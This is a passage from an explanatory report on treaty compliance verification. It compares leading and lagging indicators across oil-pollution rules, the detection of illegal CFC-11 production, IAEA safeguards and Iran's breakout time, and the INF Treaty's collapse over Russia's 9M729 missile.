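|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker cargo and ballast operations | 7,056 | 29,381 | 36,437 |
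| Tanker bilges | 36 | 1,129 | 1,165 |
| Bilges of other ships | 171 | 15,436 | 15,607 |
| Fuel sludge, all ships | 0 | 255,700 | 255,700 |

The figure for tanker operations, about 36,000 tonnes, is encouraging. It is some 96% below the million or more tonnes that Mitchell gives for the earlier practice, and errors in these rough estimates are unlikely to explain so large a fall on their own. The mechanism is also clear, because ballast water that never touches oil can't carry any into the sea. In a companion paper, Mitchell (1994) attributes the reduction to rules that prevented most violations.

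But oil also became far more expensive in the 1970s, which gave companies a reason to keep it regardless of the treaty. The low discharge estimate may also be partly derived from the equipment count. Nobody can measure the discharge from every tanker, so researchers have to make assumptions about what crews do, and they may assume that a properly equipped tanker discharges little.

The row for fuel sludge shows a larger problem. Between 1.5% and 2% of the heavy oil that ships burn as fuel is sludge that their engines can't use. Crews may burn it in an incinerator or pay to leave it in port, but they may not dump it. In 1999 they dumped about seven times as much oil in sludge as tankers released from cargo and ballast operations. Segregated ballast tanks don't prevent sludge dumping, so a regulator who watched only the equipment count would have missed most of the oil ships released.

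Equipment is also weaker evidence when it works only if the crew uses it. Water and leaked oil collect in the bilge, at the bottom of the hull, and ships carry separators to remove the oil before they pump the water out. Someone has to run and maintain the separator. Crist estimates that environmental equipment costs roughly $30,000 a year for an average ship. In his examples, an owner who lets the equipment fail and dumps the waste saves between about $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. Many countries have also failed to provide places in port for ships to leave the waste, which adds to the temptation to dump it.

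Port inspectors found that nearly half the ships they examined broke at least one rule on storing or disposing of oil, although not all of these breaches were deliberate or serious. Crist attributes the worst conduct to about 10 to 15% of the world's fleet. A segregated tank is good evidence of how a ship will operate because it keeps oil and ballast apart whoever is on duty, while a separator shows only that the crew could obey the rule if they chose to.

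### CFC-11: production near zero on paper

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. It supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere, where chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet rays. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production of CFCs by 2010 and to report their countries' production to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, so compliance looked almost perfect.

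Emissions were bound to continue after production stopped, because old foam and equipment still held CFC-11 and leaked it slowly. In 2008 they held about 1.4 million tonnes. Finding the gas in the air therefore did not prove that anyone was cheating, so scientists had to look for emissions higher than the leaks could explain.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, did this with air measurements from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In outline, the calculation is a balance:

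emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed that year.

Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so the concentration should fall steadily once emissions are low. The concentration fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The researchers calculated that average emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of about 25% (13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000).

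The concentration depends on both emissions and how quickly the gas is destroyed, so slower destruction could produce the same pattern as higher emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with detailed simulations of the atmosphere. Changes in the stratosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions, but in simulations with constant emissions the concentration still fell faster than it did in reality.

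Other measurements suggested new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, as one would expect if more of the gas was entering the air in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn readings of CFC-11 began to rise and fall with readings of industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. CFC-11 had not done so before 2013, although the other chemicals had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009.

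Montzka and colleagues then considered sources that would not break the treaty. If old foam was responsible, the share of its CFC-11 leaking each year must have doubled over 15 years, which they thought improbable. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

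### Tracing the source

The remote stations could show that emissions had risen but gave little indication of where. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where polluted air from the mainland produces short spikes in the readings. The spikes had grown since 2012. The researchers then used weather data to simulate the plumes' paths, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

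They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* put this at 40 to 60% of the global increase. Most of eastern China's increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and the probable cause, according to Nature Asia, was unreported production and use.

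The air measurements could not identify the factories or even the industry. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded no similar rise, so the source of the rest of the increase remained unclear.

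CFC-11 emissions soon fell. Park, Rigby and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, especially as some of the plants closed before the 2019 study.

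The rise in CFC-11 emissions began in 2013, and Montzka and colleagues published their finding about five years later, in May 2018. Emissions from eastern China were back to their old level about a year after that, so detection took up most of the six years. Peer review and publication accounted for only six months of the delay in detection. Most of it came from having to watch a small change long enough to be sure that it wasn't natural variation.

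Scientists had expected the concentration to start falling 1.5 to 2 times as fast after 2002, as production ended, but it didn't. The mismatch was a reason to check the forecasts but too weak a basis for accusing anyone of cheating, because emissions were steady in those years and the forecasts depended on uncertain estimates of how fast old foam leaks.

### When a late indicator is good enough

The ozone treaty could tolerate a six-year delay because the damage built up slowly, whereas six years would be far too long for a hidden nuclear weapons programme. If emissions were 13,000 tonnes too high in each year from 2013 to 2018, the total excess was 78,000 tonnes. That is less than three months of emissions at the late-1980s peak, when the world released about 350,000 tonnes a year. The concentration of CFC-11 kept falling throughout, but more slowly.

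NOAA's *Emissions of an ozone-destroying chemical are rising again* made the same judgement in 2018. Montzka expected only minor damage if someone found and stopped the source soon, and a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery if nobody did. Scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around the middle of the century. The air measurements were therefore a lagging indicator of illegal production but a leading indicator of a failed recovery. They gave decades of lead time, much longer than the response time.

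CFC-11 does its damage slowly, but gas that had already escaped could not be recovered, and it stays in the air for about 50 years. Some of the illegal gas may still be inside new foam and will leak out later, so emissions up to 2019 probably understate how much the factories made.

A lagging indicator also has to be independent of the people who break the rules. Reported production stayed near zero while the factories were running, and officials in other countries couldn't have detected them by reading the reports more carefully. The Chinese government may not have lied, since illegal factories have every reason to hide from their own regulators, and an honest government can unknowingly file a false report. The former Syrian government's false declaration had a different cause, but in both cases inspectors needed evidence that the reporting government didn't control.

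CFC-11 is unusually easy to measure independently. It lasts for decades and spreads around the globe, so countries can track the world total from a few remote stations without permission to enter anyone else's territory. Oil at sea has none of these advantages. Deliberate discharges from tankers were only about a quarter of all oil pollution, so even a perfect measurement of oil in the sea would not have shown whether tankers were obeying the rules.

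This difference helps to explain why the two regimes had opposite weaknesses. The tanker rules had a good early check on ships but no reliable measure of the final result. The ozone treaty had a reliable measure of the result, but its early indicator, reported production, was wrong. Either regime would have been safer with good indicators of both kinds, because equipment checks can miss a source of pollution that nobody thought to regulate, as they did with fuel sludge, and air measurements can detect a factory's emissions only after they begin.

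### Monitoring since the discovery

Detection was the slowest stage of the response to CFC-11, and more monitoring stations could speed it up. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma are close enough to eastern China to record its plumes, but many other industrial regions have no comparable station nearby. The Conversation (2019) reported that the tracing study had exposed shortcomings in the networks for detecting regional emissions, and argued that more stations would help scientists find future breaches faster.

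Progress since then has been slow. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties were still discussing which parts of the world lacked monitoring, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They also argued over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the treaty now covers, because atmospheric measurements did not match reported emissions. Regional stations would help show whose reports are wrong, which may be one reason the subject was contentious.

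In *Decision XXXVII/1*, the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol told the treaty's secretariat to keep assessing possible sites and to prepare the next steps with countries that volunteered. The parties set aside $100,000 for this work in 2026, which can pay for planning but is unlikely to cover building and running a network. They also asked the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, to consider paying for pilot projects.

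In July 2026, more than eight years after scientists announced the rise in CFC-11, the possible pilot sites were under discussion again, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Meanwhile, the existing monitoring network was shrinking. In September, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery was disappearing, even though the Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades.

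In November 2026 the parties agreed in Kigali to put $695 million into the Multilateral Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The fund pays mainly for developing countries to give up the controlled chemicals, so new monitoring stations will have to compete with that work for money.

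## Nuclear safeguards: from Iraq's hidden programme to Iran

Detecting illegal CFC-11 years late did little damage, but a government with plutonium metal could shape it into bomb parts in about ten days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore had to decide how much missing material should cause alarm and how quickly its inspectors must detect the loss.

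Nearly every country belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and all but five of its members have promised never to build nuclear weapons. Those that promised must declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it, an arrangement known as safeguards. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, suggests in *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* that the whole regime could be judged by the number of states that have acquired nuclear weapons since it began. That number rises only after a state has succeeded. NTI judges the inspections separately, by whether they can detect a violation.

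### Timely warning in numbers

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the bomb's metal parts. Estimates of conversion time assume the worst case, in which the state already has the factories, has practised with harmless substitutes, and has built and tested the bomb's other components.

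Inspectors should discover a loss within roughly the conversion time. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary turns this into three timeliness goals, which set how often inspectors check each kind of material. The quantities and conversion times below are the current ones, from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

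| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
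| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA now plans inspections state by state and may check less often where it has found no sign of hidden activity. But it still held Iran to the one-month goal in July 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

The goals leave less warning than they seem to. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts about three weeks before inspectors next counted the stock. Even if inspectors noticed the loss at the end of the conversion time, other governments would have no time to respond. Any real margin comes from the goals' pessimistic assumptions, since few governments have everything ready except the nuclear material. The IAEA also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter cheating, but it describes deterrence as essentially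 impossible to quantify.

More frequent checks would help but would also cause more false alarms. When inspectors test a site's accounts for missing material, the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5%. A hundred tests when nothing is missing could therefore produce five apparent losses, and someone has to investigate each one.

### Iraq: good results at the declared sites

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. Iraq had less than one significant quantity of fresh highly enriched fuel, so inspectors did not check it monthly. They repeatedly found the fuel where Iraq had said it would be.

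After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. Within months they uncovered a secret weapons programme that had employed thousands of people. Iraq was enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that American scientists had used in the 1940s and later abandoned as inefficient. It was also developing centrifuges and a bomb design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

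The earlier inspection results were accurate, because Iraq had not diverted the declared fuel. Inspectors had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had hardly tested whether it was complete. The same problem later arose with Syria's chemical weapons declaration.

The declared fuel was dangerous too. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract enough uranium from this fuel for one bomb. Inspectors counted the fuel that November and found all of it. Bombing ended the programme in January 1991, and outsiders learned of it only in 1995. If Iraq had started cutting up the fuel just after the November visit, it could have had almost six months before the next one. The IAEA estimated that converting such fuel for use in a bomb would take no more than three months.

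### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards inspections under it until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. That is about 1% of a significant quantity, so the declared amount was not alarming.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped surfaces in the laboratory where North Korea had handled it. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays in 14.35 years, almost entirely into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so its level shows when the separation took place. The share of plutonium-241 that has decayed after *t* years is

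1 − 0.5^(*t*/14.35),

or 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, every sample should have had the same age. Instead, the samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that should have come from producing it.

Within months of the IAEA's first inspection, its results contradicted North Korea's declaration, though it couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea left the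 treaty in 2003. It first tested a bomb in October 2006, 14 years after the IAEA found the discrepancy. No other state has joined the NPT, left it and tested a weapon.

The warning gave governments far more lead time than the IAEA's goals require. Their response probably delayed the bomb by several years but did not prevent it.

As with CFC-11, the warning came from physical evidence that the government could not easily alter, which inspectors in Iraq had lacked.

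### Looking for what a declaration leaves out

In 1993 the IAEA began reforms called Programme 93+2 so that it could check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at sites inspectors already visited. Others required states to grant it new rights, which it set out in 1997 in a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 changed the philosophy of verification and made it much more effective.

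The Additional Protocol widens what inspectors can observe. A state must report on its uranium mines, on related research that uses no nuclear material, and on exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. A government that wants to hide a bomb programme therefore has to keep its mining, trade and factory records consistent, and a mismatch can give inspectors a reason to visit. They may still miss a small plant if nothing in those records or in satellite images leads them to it. The protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 45 had no Additional Protocol in force, according to figures in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

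The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Its analysts list the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material, for example by taking used fuel from a declared reactor and extracting the plutonium in a hidden workshop. Inspectors then concentrate on the most important steps in those routes. The analysis deliberately leaves out the government's intentions. It can miss a route that seems too inefficient to use, as Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment would have seemed before 1991.

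For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must have found no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999. In 2024 it did so for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For another 61, it could conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

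The IAEA's broader conclusion covers hidden programmes like the one inspectors missed in Iraq, but it rests on finding no evidence of one. Its value depends on how well inspectors could have detected such a programme if it existed. The IAEA may also inspect some sites less often after reaching this conclusion, so a mistake could make later detection harder.

### Breakout time and the 2015 deal

For Iran, governments have paid most attention to breakout time, which is how long a party would need, after deciding to break a limit, to reach the capability the limit is meant to prevent. In Iran's case, this usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90% uranium-235) for one bomb. One significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran would need about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% (25 / 0.9).

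Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and separating it into a stream with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Suppose Iran starts with uranium enriched to 60% and leaves waste at 20%. Each kilogram of 90% product then needs 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of waste. The separative work is 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081, or about 2.24 units per kilogram of product. Producing enough for one bomb therefore takes 62 units.

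The next table repeats the calculation for other starting materials. It assumes the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed Iran, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. Each can do roughly 0.9 units a year, so together they could do about 4,550.

| Starting material | Waste | Work for one bomb's worth | Time at the deal's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,360 units | 14 months |
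| 3.67% uranium | 0.7% | 1,460 units | 4 months |
| 20% uranium | 5% | 260 units | 3 weeks |
| 60% uranium | 20% | 62 units | 5 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of other uranium isotopes for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% contains less than one, so the centrifuges have little left to remove.

Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with six major powers and the European Union. Before it, Iran was running about 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had plenty of low-enriched uranium. By the same arithmetic, it could have produced a bomb's worth in about two months, close to the American government's estimate of two to three. The deal halved the number of centrifuges, capped enrichment at 3.67% and limited the stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of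 uranium. That was enough for only a quarter of a bomb's worth, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. Producing the full amount would have taken about 4,400 units of enrichment work, or just under a year, which matches the deal's stated aim.

The extra time would have been of little use if nobody had noticed a violation. The deal therefore let inspectors watch the enrichment plants with cameras and other equipment, and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the supply of uranium ore concentrate. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified.

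### How the signals worsened after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Inspectors verified Iran's commitments under the deal for another year, until Iran began abandoning them in steps. The main changes came in this order:

- In July 2019 the uranium stock passed its limit, and about a week later the enrichment level did too.
- In January 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20%.
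- On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the rest of the deal, including the Additional Protocol. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.
- In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the deal had provided for.

Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment level were good leading indicators because inspectors could measure both directly, and both worsened while Iran was still months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. By 2024 American officials put this breakout time at one or two weeks. Other governments had five years to respond, and they used sanctions and several rounds of talks, but Iran never returned to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal.

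Iran announced most of these steps and let inspectors confirm them, which a government rushing to build a bomb would probably not have done. It may have wanted a larger stock to bargain with. Inspectors could tell from the measurements how far Iran's capability had grown, but not what Iran intended to do with it.

The loss of access was less dramatic than 60% enrichment, but it did more lasting damage to verification. Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency permanently lost this record for centrifuge production and stocks after Iran removed the monitoring equipment. If inspectors had been let back into the workshops in 2023, they could have counted the centrifuges there but not any that Iran had already moved.

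### Inspections after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60%, the stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

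The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. It disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group cited by Iran International. But the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors withdrew for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

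Inspectors later regained some access. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed. The thirteenth, a power plant in early construction, held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed facilities. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but inspectors couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles were doing.

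The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. When they resumed in June, the IAEA could visit only the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). That month, AFP reported that the United States said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (*Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Two days later, Iran said that inspectors could see the enrichment sites only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

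Inspectors had still not returned to those sites in November. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss inspections while it faced threats of attack. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had not seen this stock for about 17 months.

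The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists denied access among the anomalies that might point to diversion. A refusal to let inspectors count bomb-usable uranium would be a serious warning in peacetime, but it is harder to interpret when the country has just been bombed and its government has reason to fear that information about its sites will help the next attack. Iran may be hiding a weapons effort, protecting what is left of its programme or withholding access as a bargaining chip, and all three would look much the same to inspectors.

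Even with access, inspectors would need time to settle the matter. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that the inspectors' success would depend on the extent of their access. If they found 90% of the uranium enriched to 60% and Iran said the bombing had destroyed the rest, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to search damaged tunnels for evidence that it had been destroyed.

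### What breakout time leaves out

Critics object that breakout time covers only the production of weapons-grade uranium at known plants. A government also has to turn the uranium into metal and build a working bomb. Outside estimates of how long this would take Iran range from several months to more than a year. Breakout time therefore understates how long Iran would need to produce a usable weapon. It may also overstate how much warning others would get, since Iran could enrich the uranium at a secret site.

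The first omission is easier to defend. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, while a small team can design a bomb in ordinary offices and workshops. Once weapons-grade uranium leaves a monitored plant, inspectors may not find it again. It makes sense to base the warning on the last stage they can observe reliably, as long as nobody mistakes breakout time for a forecast of when Iran will have a bomb. The IAEA's definitions would give a warning even earlier, because the agency classes all uranium enriched to 20% or more as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. By that standard, Iran already had enough material before June 2025, whatever its breakout time.

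The objection about secret sites is stronger, and has become more serious since the bombing. The IAEA does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. Iran may also have moved uranium into tunnels near Natanz during the war, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

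A secret plant could be small. Outside analysts estimate that the IR-6, one of Iran's newer centrifuges, does about 5 units of enrichment work a year. Turning 60% enriched uranium into enough material for one bomb takes 62 units, which about 150 IR-6s could do in a month. That is less than 1% of the number of centrifuges installed at the declared plants before the bombing. The same machines would need about seven years if they started with natural uranium, so the danger of a small plant comes from the surviving stock of 60% uranium.

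The 2015 deal had partly answered this objection, because a secret plant would need centrifuges and uranium, and inspectors were monitoring the supply of both. Breakout time was therefore a better guide in 2017 than in 2025. In early June 2025 inspectors had directly verified nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, but they had not been inside its centrifuge workshops for more than four years.

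## The INF and New START treaties: strong verification and early signs of collapse

Inspectors can have strong rights on paper and still lose sight of a programme, as they did in Iran. In April 2026 researchers tried to measure the rights on paper. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students took part in a two-day research sprint on arms control and AI governance, organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. One team scored 31 arms control agreements for the intensity of their verification, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Wan, Miars and colleagues describe the score in *Trust but Quantify*. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

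- Mechanism count is the number of separate means of checking (weight 2.0).
- Access depth is how much inspectors may see (weight 2.0).
- Trigger automaticity is whether inspections happen automatically or the inspected country can delay or refuse them (weight 1.5).
- Phase coverage is how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover (weight 1.5).
- Inspector independence is whether a third party inspects or the parties inspect each other.
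- The last variable covers provisions on national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that each country runs for itself.

The team gives the last two variables less weight because it regards them as institutional architecture rather than direct checks. The weights are the team's judgement, and users can adjust them in an online tool to see how the ranking changes.

START I and New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles. These three have the highest scores, but none of them is still in force:

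| Agreement | Score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Ended in August 2019 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.82 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
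| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the seabed) | 13.82 | In force |

Strict verification probably didn't cause these endings. Countries demand it when they distrust each other and the weapons matter, which is also when a treaty is likely to run into trouble. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to insist on checking each other. A two-country treaty also ends when either country leaves, while a treaty with many members can survive losing several. START I ended on schedule, and New START took its place in 2011.

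A treaty can also remain in force without working. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviewed 35 years of the US State Department's annual compliance reports. From 1984 until as late as 2005, American officials judged that Moscow was running an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspection system, and it stayed in force throughout.

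At most, the score could predict how likely inspectors are to find the kind of violation a treaty lets them look for. It describes the treaty's text, not how the treaty currently operates. The INF Treaty's score of 53.74 almost certainly reflects inspections that stopped in 2001, 18 years before the treaty ended. The score also doesn't measure whether the parties still want the agreement.

### A missile that two kinds of test concealed

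The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases, storage sites and test facilities named in the treaty, and each side kept monitors outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. The treaty had no end date, but these inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed.

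From then on, each country had only its own satellites and sensors. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, had told the Senate that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of seeing some sign of any militarily meaningful deployment. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that negotiators wanted to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond.

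American intelligence believes that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. In a 2018 briefing, Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. It first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which the treaty also allowed. Only someone who knew that both tests used the same missile could tell that Russia was building a banned weapon.

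Even the range was hard to establish. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, but a single flight may not show that distance because the missile can turn or land early. Analysts therefore had to combine data from several flights with estimates of the missile's weight and fuel.

The main dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*:

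| Date | Signal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Russian leaders threaten to leave the treaty | Everyone |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin | Russia and American intelligence |
| Late 2011 | American officials report concerns about the tests | Members of Congress, in briefings |
| May 2013 | The United States complains to Russia | The two governments |
| January 2014 | The United States warns NATO | Allied governments |
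| July 2014 | The United States accuses Russia of a violation | Everyone |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | American intelligence, then the press in February 2017 |
| November 2017 | The United States names the missile | Everyone |

American intelligence thus saw the first tests about eight years before deployment. By Nitze's standard the monitoring worked reasonably well, even without inspectors. The response took most of that time. The United States needed about three years to reach a conclusion and another year and a half to raise it with Moscow. The treaty's own commission for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, did not meet about the missile until November 2016, roughly a month before Russia deployed it.

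Part of the delay was unavoidable. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched. This explains the delay up to 2011 better than it explains the gap between the briefings to Congress and the complaint to Russia. Two senators asked in 2014 whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010.

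Meanwhile, the public indicators looked good. The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (September 2007) listed the INF Treaty among agreements that had completed their reductions. The reductions were real, but counting the old missiles destroyed could not reveal a new one. According to Ford, the State Department's compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 stated that no INF issues had been raised. That may have been literally true, since American diplomats did not complain to Russia until May 2013, but whether anyone has raised a problem is a poor measure of whether one exists.

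### Would longer inspections have helped?

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that governments should not weaken verification when relations improve. In 1987, ten years of inspections after the eliminations seemed enough, but nobody could foresee how relations would change.

Continued inspections would probably have raised questions earlier without settling the dispute. Inspectors at a base or test site might have noticed an unfamiliar launcher and asked about it. But they could go only to sites named in the treaty, and Podvig and Woolf point out that negotiators had designed the procedures to eliminate the missiles of the 1980s. The procedures were not meant to establish what a new missile could do. In 2019 Andrea Thompson, the State Department's top arms control official, said that even an inspection of the 9M729 would not confirm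 how far it could fly.

### Russia's denials and counter-charges

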